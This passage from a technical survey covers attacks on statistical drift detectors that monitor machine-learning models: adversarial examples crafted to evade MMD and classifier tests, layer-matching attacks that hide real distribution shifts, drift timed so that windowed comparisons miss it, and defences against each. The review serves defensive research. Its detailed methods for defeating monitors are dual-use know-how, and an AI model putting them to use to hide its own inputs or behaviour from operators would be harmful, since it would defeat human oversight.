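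A more careful attacker sends inputs that are common enough to pass an outlier detector. In Anthropic's example, a request for expert data analysis looks harmless on its own, and the campaign is visible only across tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts. Suppose such requests normally make up 1% of traffic, and an attacker who sends only these requests comes to account for 1% of all traffic. Their frequency then rises to 1.99%. A test that counts only these requests needs about 3,300 inputs per window for 95% power, compared with about 55,000 current inputs for the accuracy test. If the attacker accounts for only 0.1% of traffic, the counting test needs about 230,000 inputs per window, or 70 times as many. The operator also has to know which type of request to count, or train a classifier to find it.

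## Evasion by altering the inputs

An attacker can also alter each input slightly, rather than send fewer of them, so that the input still serves the attack but lacks what the detector measures. A photograph of an aircraft still shows the same aircraft after every pixel has changed by up to 3% of its range, but a neural network may compute very different features from it. Researchers first studied such changes in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool classifiers. A window of adversarial examples has drifted, so a two-sample test should in principle detect it.

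### Early tests for adversarial examples

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect adversarial inputs. They argued that a classifier is accurate on data that resemble its training data, so inputs that reliably fool it must follow a different distribution. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, MMD detected adversarial inputs in samples of 10 to 100 inputs, and 50 were often enough. The attacks aimed to fool the classifier and did not try to evade the MMD test.

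The argument is sound if an input determines its correct label, because identical input distributions would then produce the same error rate. But it doesn't limit how many inputs a test may need to detect a difference. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks could defeat their approach, though these attacks would require more computation.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know a detector exists, the second knows all its parameters, and the third knows how the operator trained it but not the resulting parameters. For the second kind, they used gradient descent to minimise a function that is low only if the altered image stays close to the original, the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it. This attack evaded all ten detectors.

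One of the ten, a second proposal by Grosse and colleagues, was a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. An attack that targeted the extended classifier succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion.

MMD itself did badly on photographs. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that the test usually failed to detect the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attack methods and reached the same conclusion. None of these methods was designed to evade the test, so the failure came from the usual weakness of a fixed Gaussian kernel on images rather than from evasion.

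### A kernel on the classifier's features

Gao and colleagues blame the failure on three things: the Gaussian kernel compares raw pixels, nobody had tuned its width, and the permutation test assumes independent inputs. Their own test, semantic-aware MMD, addresses the first two by applying the deep kernel's formula to features from a late layer of a classifier trained on normal images. Adversarial examples fool a classifier by changing its features, so these features should reveal them. Only the widths of the two Gaussian kernels and the weight ε that combines them still have to be trained.

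Semantic-aware MMD had the highest power of the tests compared for each of the six attacks, when samples contained 500 images and pixels changed by at most 8 out of 255 levels. It also worked when the attack targeted a different network from the one that supplied the features.

The third problem arises, for example, when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph. Gao and colleagues replace the permutations with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated between neighbouring inputs. This correction matters less for drift monitoring than the other two changes, because a permutation test already controls its false-alarm rate if the normal inputs are independent.

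Gao and colleagues also claimed that their test resists attackers who know about it. The operator trains the kernel on part of the incoming data after the attacker has sent it, so the attacker cannot know the kernel's final parameters. Gao and colleagues simulated an attack on a version with fixed parameters. When the attack tried to fool the classifier as well as evade the test, only 61% of the altered images fooled the classifier, and semantic-aware MMD still detected them. But training changes only three parameters, and the network that computes the features stays the same. An attacker who knows that network can target the features directly.

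### Lowering the test criterion

In 2022, two groups published attacks on two-sample tests themselves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, start from a reference sample S_P and a drifted sample S_Q that a test can easily tell apart. The attacker may change every coordinate of every input in S_Q by at most ε, a limit on the size of the change that has nothing to do with the ε in the kernel. The attack looks for the altered sample with the lowest test criterion:

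$$\tilde S_Q = \arg\min_{S \,\in\, B_\epsilon(S_Q)} \hat J(S_P, S), \qquad \hat J = \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here B_ε(S_Q) is the set of all samples within the limit, and Ĵ is the estimated signal-to-noise ratio that training maximises for a deep kernel. The operator adjusts the kernel to raise Ĵ, and the attacker adjusts the data to lower it. The attack uses projected gradient descent:

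1. Compute how a small change in each coordinate of each input would affect Ĵ.
2. Move every coordinate one step in the direction that lowers Ĵ.
3. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for 50 steps, with smaller steps when progress slows, and keep the sample with the lowest Ĵ.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of several tests' criteria to fool them all at once. Xu and colleagues call this the ensemble attack and applied it to six tests. They trained each test on unaltered data, then gave the attacker full knowledge of its parameters. The CIFAR-10 task compared photographs of cats and dogs, and the attack altered the dog photographs. The other tasks were similar to those used to evaluate the deep kernel.

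The table shows percentage power under attack at the 5% significance level. Without the attack, each of the four listed tests had at least 90% power on every task. In the last column, an alarm from any of the six tests counts as a detection. Two of the six compare kernel averages at a few chosen points or frequencies.

| Task | Inputs per window | Limit ε | Deep kernel | Gaussian, trained width | C2ST, accuracy | C2ST, logit | Any of six tests |
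|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 100 | 0.05 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Ten-dimensional mixture | 3,000 | 0.05 | 25.9 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 73.4 |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 42.2 |
| MNIST, real and generated | 500 | 0.05 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 500 | 0.0314 | 18.7 | 27.9 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 42.9 |

The deep kernel's power fell from 100% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and to 9% on MNIST. Its extra flexibility gave no general protection, and on CIFAR-10 it kept less power than an ordinary Gaussian kernel. Some detection rates were below 5%, meaning those altered windows raised fewer alarms than windows of normal data would.

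The last column makes the six tests together look safer than they are. Each test runs at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests. If the six were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 26% of windows without drift, which is more than the 21% alarm rate under attack on MNIST.

How small the changes are depends on the data. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, but for Blob, whose clusters have a standard deviation of about 0.17, a limit of 0.05 on the changes is nearly 30% of that.

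In the ten-dimensional mixture, changes are limited to 5% of a standard deviation, which is too little to undo the drift. The drift gives one pair of coordinates in each cluster a correlation of +0.5 or −0.5, and changes of this size can weaken it only to about +0.4 or −0.4. The two samples therefore still differ substantially, and the attack succeeds by exploiting weaknesses in tests that have already been trained. An operator who trained a new kernel on part of the altered window might still detect the drift, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

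### What the theorem does and does not prove

Xu and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about power. For m training inputs and n test inputs in d dimensions, they state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the power under attack is at least

$$\Phi\left[\sqrt{n}\left(J^* - \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\log\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\delta}} - \frac{C_2 L\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\log\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}\right) - C_3\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\alpha}}\right]$$

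J* is the criterion for the best kernel without an attack, L limits how fast the kernel can change with its inputs, and the C's are constants. A larger ε, a higher dimension or a less smooth kernel lowers this bound.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the detector's power. An attack can reduce this bound without reducing the actual power, so the theorem does not prove that any attack works. Xu and colleagues conclude only that a successful attack could exist.

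The guarantee also does not hold in general. As n grows, the term with J* grows like √n, while the term with ε hardly grows. The guarantee therefore implies that, with enough training and test data, the power approaches 100% under any attack of fixed size. This is false if, for example, P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and Q is the same distribution with mean 0.05. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 can subtract 0.05 from every input. The altered data then follow P exactly, so the alarm rate stays at the significance level however much data there is.

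The error is in the proof, which bounds how far the effect of the alterations can differ from its average and then treats that average as zero. The average approaches zero only as ε does. An intermediate step gives a weaker but valid bound, which is that the alterations can change the estimate of MMD² by at most 4Lε√d, whatever the sample size. The factor √d helps to explain why images are vulnerable. With an ε of 0.0314, an image with 3,072 pixel values can move a Euclidean distance of 1.74, even though no single value changes by more than ε. The evidence that these tests are vulnerable comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

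### Matching normal data at every layer

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) presents the statistical indistinguishability attack, which alters a set of inputs so that a network's representations of them follow the same distribution as those of normal inputs. The attack does not target a particular trained test.

Semantic-aware MMD easily detects ordinary adversarial examples. For three standard attacks on CIFAR-10, it needed at most 50 of them to reach a detection rate of 100%. Altering the adversarial images to match normal ones at the layer this test uses lowered its detection rate to 1% with 100 images. But MMD tests on most earlier layers still detected between 80% and 100% of the altered sets. In another experiment, an attack on the fifth layer lowered detection there to 3%, but a test on the fourteenth layer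 still detected every set.

The full attack therefore covers all N layers at once. It starts with normal images x_j and looks for changes Δ_j that minimise

$$\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0 + \Delta) + \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}(x_j + \Delta_j,\, t_j)$$

X₀ is the set of starting images, and X_g is a set of normal images that serves as a guide. MMD_i compares the two sets by their representations at layer i. The loss 𝓛 is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to t_j, the wrong class the attacker chose. The weight γ balances evading the tests against fooling the classifier. No pixel value may change by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

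| Weight γ | Images that fool the classifier | Detection by semantic-aware MMD, 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At γ = 32, tests at the individual layers detected at most 3% of sets of 100 images. Gao and colleagues had found that evading their test made images worse at fooling the classifier. The last row shows the same tradeoff, but the middle row shows that an attacker can nearly avoid it. Semantic-aware MMD probably seemed secure in the earlier experiment more because the attack was weak than because the test trained on incoming data, since Kaya and colleagues also let the test train on altered images.

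An older attack alters each image to resemble a single normal image. It can evade detectors that check inputs one at a time, but tests on whole sets still detected it more than 60% of the time in most layers. The new attack matches the altered set to the normal set as a whole, so an image does not have to resemble the same normal image in every layer.

The attack also weakened detectors that check single inputs. In one experiment, a detector set to accept 95% of normal images wrongly accepted 19% of foreign images (photographs of house numbers) before the attack and 95% afterwards. An outlier detector that uses the same representation is therefore not a reliable backup.

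An expert can tell normal windows from altered ones by labelling a few images. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94% of normal test images, so the expert should find about one error or none among ten normal images, but nine or ten errors among ten images altered with γ = 32. A detector without labels cannot see this difference because it cannot check whether the classifier is right.

### Hiding a real drift

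Kaya and colleagues also applied the attack to two drifts that did not involve adversarial examples. In the first, the photographs changed from Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s, and the detector used a C2ST on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. In the second, simulated snow covered the images of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, and the detector used MMD on a late layer of a classifier. Both detectors reached 100% detection with 100 images per window.

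The attacker then altered the drifted images to match the old ones. For the aircraft, this meant giving the 747s the same distribution of features as the 737s. Detection fell to 0% in both experiments, even with 300 images per window.

The attack was easier here than with adversarial examples because the altered images did not have to fool a classifier, so Kaya and colleagues dropped the second term of the objective for the aircraft. They do not report the classifier's accuracy on the altered snow images, so we don't know whether the hidden drift still did any harm. The aircraft example is closer to a real evasion, since a photograph of a 747 still shows a 747 after the attack and the operator would not learn that the aircraft had changed.

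### Defences and their costs

Xu and colleagues propose training the deep kernel on attacked data. Each training step first alters the current inputs to lower Ĵ, then adjusts the kernel to raise Ĵ on the altered inputs:

$$\max_{\omega}\; \min_{S \,\in\, B_\epsilon(S_Q)} \hat J(S_P, S; k_\omega)$$

where ω stands for the kernel's parameters. The table gives the power of this robust kernel, in per cent, and what it adds to the six earlier tests.

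| Task | Robust kernel, no attack | Robust kernel, attack | Six tests, attack | Six tests and robust kernel, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 100 | 19 | 85 | 89 |
| Ten-dimensional mixture | 61 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| Higgs | 53 | 23 | 42 | 54 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98 | 21 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 91 | 43 | 95 |

On the two image tasks, the robust kernel kept nearly all its power. On the Gaussian mixture, it detected the drift only 61% of the time without an attack and never with one, while the ordinary deep kernel detected it 100% and 26% of the time, respectively. Xu and colleagues suggest that the alterations during training may have mixed the two samples so thoroughly that there was little left to learn, and that robust training needs more data than the experiment provided.

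The good results on images may not hold against every attacker. The operator trained the robust kernel with the same limit ε that the attacker later used, and the attacker divided their effort among seven tests. An attack with a larger limit, or one aimed only at the robust kernel, might do more damage.

Running several different tests is a simpler defence, but it helps only if the attacker does not target all of them. Xu and colleagues found that a group of tests sometimes withstood an attack on one type of test, but an ensemble attack, which targets all the tests together, greatly reduced the group's power. Attacks on five of the six tests sometimes worked on the sixth too. A group also needs a correction for multiple testing, which reduces its power.

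The match with normal data is never perfect, so more data make the attack easier to detect. With 1,000 adversarial examples to train the kernel and 1,000 more for the test, semantic-aware MMD detected Kaya and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 in 78% of trials, with 4% false alarms. The best test at a single layer detected it in only 27%, with about 8% false alarms. Using this much data delays detection, because 2,000 of the attacker's inputs have to arrive first, compared with about 50 for ordinary adversarial examples. Kaya and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with the aircraft or the snow, so the result does not show how much data it would take to detect a hidden drift.

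The operator can also take the features from a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Only 42% of the altered images fooled such a classifier, and semantic-aware MMD detected 37% of sets of 300. When the limit on pixel changes was raised from 0.03 to 0.07, 82% of the images fooled the classifier, but detection rose only to 46%. Such training often lowers a classifier's accuracy on normal data, although Xu and colleagues cite researchers who dispute that it has to.

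### How much secrecy helps

Most of these results assume an attacker who knows the detector's trained parameters. Both groups also simulated an attacker who has to practise on a substitute instead. Xu and colleagues trained substitute tests with different random seeds, and Kaya and colleagues trained a second network. The table shows how often the real detector raised an alarm, in per cent.

| Detector | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker uses a substitute |
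|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel, MNIST | 8.7 | 56.4 |
| Gaussian kernel with trained width, MNIST | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| C2ST with accuracy, MNIST | 0.3 | 41.8 |
| C2ST with logit, MNIST | 0.5 | 47.1 |
| Any of six tests, MNIST | 21.3 | 75.1 |
| MMD at the best single layer, CIFAR-10, 100 images | 3 | 84 |

Secrecy helped most where the detector contained a trained network, because two networks trained separately fail on different inputs. A Gaussian kernel has only one trained parameter, its width, so the substitute was probably almost identical to the original.

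Using a substitute network also made the images in Kaya and colleagues' attack less effective. Only 46% of them fooled an unknown network of the same design as the substitute, compared with 97% when the attacker knew the network. When the designs differed, 24% to 46% of the images fooled the unknown network, and tests at the best layer detected 89% to 99% of sets of 100 images. These detection rates overstate what an operator could achieve, because the operator would not know in advance which layer to test. Averaged over all layers, detection was between 20% and 58%.

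Hiding only the type of test did not improve detection. Kaya and colleagues optimised their images against MMD and then ran a C2ST on the same representations. With 300 images for the test and another 300 for training, the C2ST detected at most 6% of the altered sets, about the same as MMD. If two sets have almost the same distribution of features, it is hard to tell them apart with any test on those features. An operator who wants to keep something secret should therefore hide the representation, which rules out public networks like the one in the aircraft experiment.

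Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden classifier follows this principle by using features that the public classifier does not. In the single-layer experiments, images that matched normal data at one layer often stood out at another, which supports the idea. However, an attacker who learns about the hidden representation can add it to the attack objective just like another layer, so the operator must avoid responding to alarms in ways that reveal the representation.

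### What the attacker has to control

In both sets of experiments, the attacker altered every input in the current window. For the aircraft and the snow, this means altering all the drifted images. If snow falls on every camera and the attacker controls only one, the images from the others will still cause an alarm. An attacker who is the only source of the drift has an easier task, because the rest of the window is normal and drift in a small share of the inputs is harder to detect even without the attack. Xu and colleagues leave attacks that alter only some of the inputs to future work.

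Optimising many inputs jointly also takes computing power, though not a prohibitive amount. Kaya and colleagues needed about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics processor to alter 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-50, a common image network. A standard attack took one and a half minutes. The ensemble attack of Xu and colleagues needs a lot of memory for large windows, and the attacker has to tune its weights by hand for each dataset.

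How freely an attacker can alter inputs also depends on the type of data. A photograph has thousands of values that can each change a little without altering what it shows. Xu and colleagues also fooled tests on physics measurements and simulated numbers, but they could set each value freely within the limit. Packet sizes and malware cannot be changed as freely, so these experiments do not show how well the attacks would work on network traffic or programs. However, Kaya and colleagues point to security research from 2002 and 2006 that applied the same underlying idea to intrusion detectors, evading them by automatically modifying attacks to match a system's normal statistical profile.

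## Monitoring a stream, and drift timed to escape the windows

An attacker who cannot alter the inputs much may still be able to choose when to send them. Whether timing can hide a drift depends on which current and reference windows the detector compares. The current window usually holds a fixed number of the latest inputs. Hinder and colleagues describe three common choices for the reference window in their survey of drift detection. A fixed reference keeps the same inputs until the operator replaces them. A growing reference keeps its starting point and adds new data as the stream continues. A sliding reference has a constant length and moves just behind the current window.

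Windowing also affects how large a drift appears. *The Window Dilemma* gives the example of a bell-shaped variable whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If this stretch is split into two windows at step k, the average means are about k/20 before the split and (k + 100)/20 after it. They differ by 5 wherever the split falls, which is half the total change. The paper also notes that a detector reacts faster with small windows but needs larger ones for slow drift.

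### Repeated tests and false alarms

A detector that repeatedly tests a stream will eventually raise a false alarm. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and it soon becomes impractical as that number grows. For 10,000 tests, it lowers the level of each to 0.000005, and a permutation test needs about 200,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

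Repeated testing produces too many false alarms even when each test pools all the data so far. In *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022) drew two growing samples from the same normal distribution and ran a t-test at the 5% level after every new batch. The share of runs with a false alarm eventually reached 60%. With the logit version of the C2ST, it was more than 60% after 20 batches.

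### Choosing the average time between false alarms

One remedy is to accept false alarms but control how often they happen. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, let the operator choose the average number of inputs before a false alarm, for example 5,000. The detector tests after every input, so each test should have a false-alarm probability of 1/5,000, given that no earlier test raised an alarm.

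A constant threshold does not achieve this, because successive windows overlap. If the current window holds W inputs, the second test shares W − 1 of them with the first. When the first test has raised no alarm, the second is therefore unlikely to raise one either, and its false-alarm probability drops by an unknown amount. Cobb and colleagues instead calculate a separate threshold for each of the first W tests:

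1. Draw 2W − 1 inputs at random from the reference data to imitate a stream, and use the rest as the reference window.
2. Slide a window of W inputs along the imitation stream and compute the statistic at each of its W positions.
3. Repeat this for many random draws.
4. Set the first threshold so that a fraction 1/5,000 of the imitation streams exceed it. Discard those streams, set the second threshold in the same way for the remaining ones, and continue.

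The threshold stays constant after W tests, because from then on the inputs in every window have been through the same number of earlier tests.

In simulations with 1,000 reference inputs and a window of 25, the average time to a false alarm was within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods missed the target by 19% to 25% on average. The more accurate thresholds did not slow detection at the same false-alarm rate. Cobb and colleagues also used MMD to monitor tissue scans, after an autoencoder had reduced each scan to 32 numbers. The reference data were 20,000 scans from three hospitals. The target average time to a false alarm was 5,000 scans, and the measured average was 4,949. When the scans started to come from a fourth hospital, the detector raised an alarm after 53 scans on average, when about half of its 100-scan window came from the new hospital.

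A detector with this setting has a 5% chance of a false alarm within the first 256 inputs and a 63% chance within the first 5,000. Like the earlier guarantees, these figures assume independent inputs.

### E-values

The other remedy limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream, however long it is and however often the detector tests. It uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 when there is no drift. An e-value is like a gambler's capital in a fair game.

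Suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1. In each round, a coin toss decides whether the next input comes from the reference data or the current data. The gambler sees the input, divides the capital between "reference" and "current", and gets back double the stake on the correct answer. Without drift, the input contains no information about its source, so no strategy makes a profit on average. If there is drift, a classifier can guide the stakes. A gambler who puts 90% on the correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.8, so it grows to 18.9 after five such rounds and 34 after six.

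The detector raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, which gives a significance level of 5%. If the capital had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 on a stream without drift, a gambler who stopped at that point would have more than the starting capital of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. For a significance level α, the alarm threshold is 1/α.

Overconfidence can ruin the gambler even when there is drift. If the classifier is right 60% of the time and the gambler bets 60% of the capital on its answer and the rest on the other, each round multiplies the capital by 1.2 when the classifier is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong. The capital then takes about 150 rounds to grow twentyfold. If the gambler instead bets 90% on the classifier's answer, the capital typically shrinks by about a quarter per round. The detector then misses the drift, but the limit on false alarms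 still holds.

### A classifier test with e-values

Pandeva and colleagues turn this game into a version of the C2ST, which they call E-C2ST. It processes the data in batches that contain both reference and current inputs:

1. Train a classifier on the earlier batches, with some of the data set aside to decide when to stop training.
2. Use its predictions to bet on the labels of the new batch, and multiply the capital by the result.
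3. Raise an alarm if the capital has reached 20. Otherwise, add the batch to the data for training and return to the first step.

The method tests on every batch after the first and then trains on it, whereas an ordinary C2ST has to split its data between testing and training. To guard against overconfidence, the gambler keeps a share λ of the capital out of each bet. Keeping back 75% turns the 90% stakes above into 60% stakes. After each batch, the method calculates which λ would have worked best and uses it for the next batch.

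The experiments used the Blob data, photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, and real and generated handwritten digits. In all three, E-C2ST reached full power with less data than the other classifier tests, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. With batches of 64, it reached full power at a sample size of about 384 for the faces and 896 for the digits, but it had less power than the others on the smallest samples of faces. The comparison favours E-C2ST somewhat, because the other tests had only a seventh of the data left for the final test.

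Smaller batches of 16 or 32 gave earlier alarms but required more training runs, since the classifier trains again after every batch. Batches of 8 made training unstable and reduced power on the digits.

In these experiments, the two samples differed from the first batch on, but a monitor may run for months before anything changes. Until then, the classifier has no difference to learn, and lost bets reduce the capital. If the capital has fallen to 0.1 when the drift begins, it has to grow by a factor of 200 instead of 20. Each batch also needs fresh reference inputs, because the classifier could otherwise win bets without any drift by recognising inputs it has already trained on.

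### Drift that no comparison of windows can detect

Both remedies limit false alarms, but neither helps detect drift when the two windows contain the same mixture of old and new data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, by Hinder and colleagues, identifies exactly which drifts escape detection for this reason.

Let D_t be the distribution of the data at time t, and let 𝒲 be the set of all pairs of windows that the detector compares. Hinder and colleagues consider the limit of unlimited data, in which sampling errors vanish, and a distance that is zero only for identical distributions. Their theorem states that the detector misses the drift if and only if the two windows in every pair have the same average distribution. If data arrive at a constant rate, this means that

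$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} D_t(S)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} D_t(S)\,dt \quad \text{for all } (W_1, W_2) \in \mathcal{W}$$

for every event S, where |W| is the length of a window and D_t(S) is the probability of S at time t. The proof is short. The distance is zero only if the two average distributions are identical, and they are identical only if they give every event the same probability.

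To construct a hidden drift, take two different distributions P and Q and let

$$D_t = f(t)\,P + (1 - f(t))\,Q$$

where f(t), the share of P at time t, varies but has the same average over both windows of every pair. The distance does not appear in this condition. MMD, the Wasserstein distance, a deep kernel and a trained classifier all miss such a drift, because the windows they compare do not differ.

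A detector that compares two sliding windows of 100 inputs each can miss the drift in a stream that alternates between 50 inputs from P and 50 from Q. Wherever a window starts, it contains exactly 50 inputs from each distribution. For example, a window that starts 20 inputs into a P block contains the remaining 30 inputs from that block, 50 from Q, and 20 from the next P block. The average distribution in each window is therefore always ½P + ½Q, even though the source changes every 50 inputs. With windows of 50, the detector would at some point compare a window entirely from P with one entirely from Q.

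For the three kinds of reference window, and a current window of length l that moves forward with every input, the theorem gives these results:

| Reference window | Drifts that escape in the limit |
|---|---|
| Sliding, length l | f repeats with period l |
| Fixed | After the reference window, f repeats with period l and has the same average as in the reference window |
| Growing | f varies only within the initial reference window, then stays constant at its average there |

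If the detector instead moves its windows forward in whole chunks, it can miss any drift within a chunk, provided the chunks have the same average.

### The experiment

Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated streams of 1,000 inputs, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and reference window. The current window held 100 inputs, and the fixed and growing references started with 100 or 150. Their detector used MMD with 2,500 permutations, and they recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of these values. A single 0.00 means both percentiles round to zero, so the detector found the drift.

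| Stream | Fixed, 100 | Fixed, 150 | Growing, 100 | Growing, 150 | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 100 inputs, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 150 inputs, then constant | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 100 inputs, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
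| Irregular for 150 inputs, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |

The drift went undetected in ten of the 25 combinations, as the theorem predicts for all ten. Hinder and colleagues mention one exception without identifying it, presumably the growing reference of 150 in the last row. The theorem predicts detection there, but the 90th percentile of the p-values is 0.02 instead of zero. At least 90% of those runs still had a p-value below the usual 5%.

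The p-values of the hidden drifts are surprisingly high. Repeated tests on a stream without drift would normally produce some low p-values by chance. Even with nine independent tests, the smallest p-value would fall below 0.22 about 89% of the time, yet for every hidden drift it stayed above roughly that value in at least 90% of the runs. This is probably because the windows contained P and Q in almost exactly the same proportions, whereas the proportions in randomly mixed data vary. An operator could treat a long series of unusually high p-values as a warning sign.

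The same failure to detect periodic changes can be useful. Hinder and colleagues applied a detector with two sliding windows to pressure readings from a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows, the detector reported weekends as drift. With one-week windows, each window contained a full cycle of demand, and the detector mainly reported the leak they wanted to find. Windows of six and a half days did not cancel out the weekly cycle.

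### How precise the timing has to be

Hinder and colleagues warn that these hidden drifts "might be numerically unstable" and leave the question to later work. Their earlier survey cited theoretical work suggesting that drift rarely averages out in practice. The experiment supports some caution, since most of the streams escaped only one or two of the five reference windows.

With small windows, however, the attacker does not need to know the exact length. Suppose the windows hold 100 inputs but the attacker alternates 55 inputs from P with 55 from Q. The numbers of inputs from P in two neighbouring windows differ by at most 10. Even if the test can tell P and Q apart perfectly, it needs a difference of about 14 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. An error of 10% in the attacker's guess therefore does not expose the drift. Timing is harder if the detector counts inputs and the attacker times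 the drift by the clock, because the number of inputs per hour depends on other users' traffic.

### What a clean reference rules out

If a fixed reference contains only data from P, the theorem implies that no timing can hide Q. To stay hidden, Q would need an average share of zero in every later window, as in the reference. Since a share cannot be negative, Q could never appear. This result holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and it fails if the reference is contaminated.

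The argument applies to new kinds of data, but not to familiar kinds arriving in a new order. Suppose normal traffic is an even mixture of two types of request. If the requests then start arriving in alternating blocks of 50 of each type, every window of 100 has the same average as the reference, so comparing windows with a fixed reference does not reveal the change.

Sliding windows that start on clean data have a similar protection, because to escape completely, the window after a clean one would have to be clean too, and so would the next. The alternating stream escapes completely only if it is already alternating when monitoring begins. If the alternation starts later, the detector at first compares pure P with a mixture of P and Q, and has about 200 inputs in which to raise an alarm. After that, both windows contain the mixture and the drift is hidden. A clean fixed reference still differs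 from the mixture, so later tests can still detect the drift.

### Slow drift

Real windows are limited in size, so an attacker can avoid even this initial contrast by raising the share of Q slowly. Suppose the share rises evenly from 0% to 100% over 10,000 inputs. Two neighbouring windows of 100 inputs then differ by only 1 percentage point on average, while chance makes the difference vary with a standard deviation of up to 7 points. Each test is therefore only slightly more likely to raise an alarm than it would be without drift, even though the data changes completely over the whole stream.

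When the detector compares each window with a fixed reference of 100 clean inputs, the change accumulates. By input 1,000, the current window contains nine or ten inputs from Q. If the test can distinguish them from clean inputs, five are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. At a stricter level of 0.02%, to allow for repeated testing, 12 are enough, and the window contains that many by about input 1,250.

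A growing reference lies between the two. It absorbs part of the drift, so its average share of Q is about half the share in the current window. The difference still increases, but half as fast as with a fixed reference.

Larger sliding windows also help. With windows of 1,000, the difference between neighbouring windows is 10 points and the standard deviation is at most about 2, so the drift is easy to detect. In general, with windows ten times as long, a detector can find an increase that is about 32 times slower. The attacker can slow the drift further, but then needs far more time to complete the change.

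Ordinary changes in the data also accumulate against a fixed reference, which led to the almost daily alarms in the year of encrypted traffic. The operator eventually has to replace the reference, and the new one may include data from a slow attacker.

Evidence of drift can also disappear when the monitored model adapts to new data. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that add up a classifier's excess errors and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Their classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, kept learning from labelled data. At one threshold, the detector missed 8% of the drifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the classifier recovered from the larger drifts before the total could reach the threshold. These detectors need labels and the study involved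 no attacker, but a sliding reference similarly loses evidence as it takes in new data.

### Combining window schemes

To escape detection, a drift has to satisfy the theorem's condition for every pair of windows that the operator compares, so adding a second comparison scheme can make escape harder but never easier. Whether it helps depends on the scheme. The periodic stream in the experiment escaped both the sliding windows and a fixed reference of 100 inputs, which is one full period. A fixed reference of 150 inputs detected it, because the average over one and a half periods differs from the average over one.

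Two sliding windows of different lengths both miss a periodic drift if their lengths are multiples of its period. For example, windows of 100 and 150 inputs both miss the drift in a stream that alternates between 25 inputs from P and 25 from Q. Windows of 100 and 101 have no common period except 1, so in theory every drift is detected by at least one of them. But in practice the window of 101 does little better than the window of 100 on the original stream of alternating blocks of 50, because the extra input changes the proportions of P and Q in the window by at most about 1%.

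Sliding windows and a growing reference complement each other better. A drift that escapes the sliding windows has to repeat indefinitely, and one that escapes the growing reference has to stop after the initial window. In an unlimited stream, no drift can do both, and no stream in the experiment escaped both. The proofs by Hinder and colleagues leave an exception for streams of limited length, where a drift whose swings grow over time can escape both. A fixed reference would reveal that drift, so an operator with enough data could run all three.

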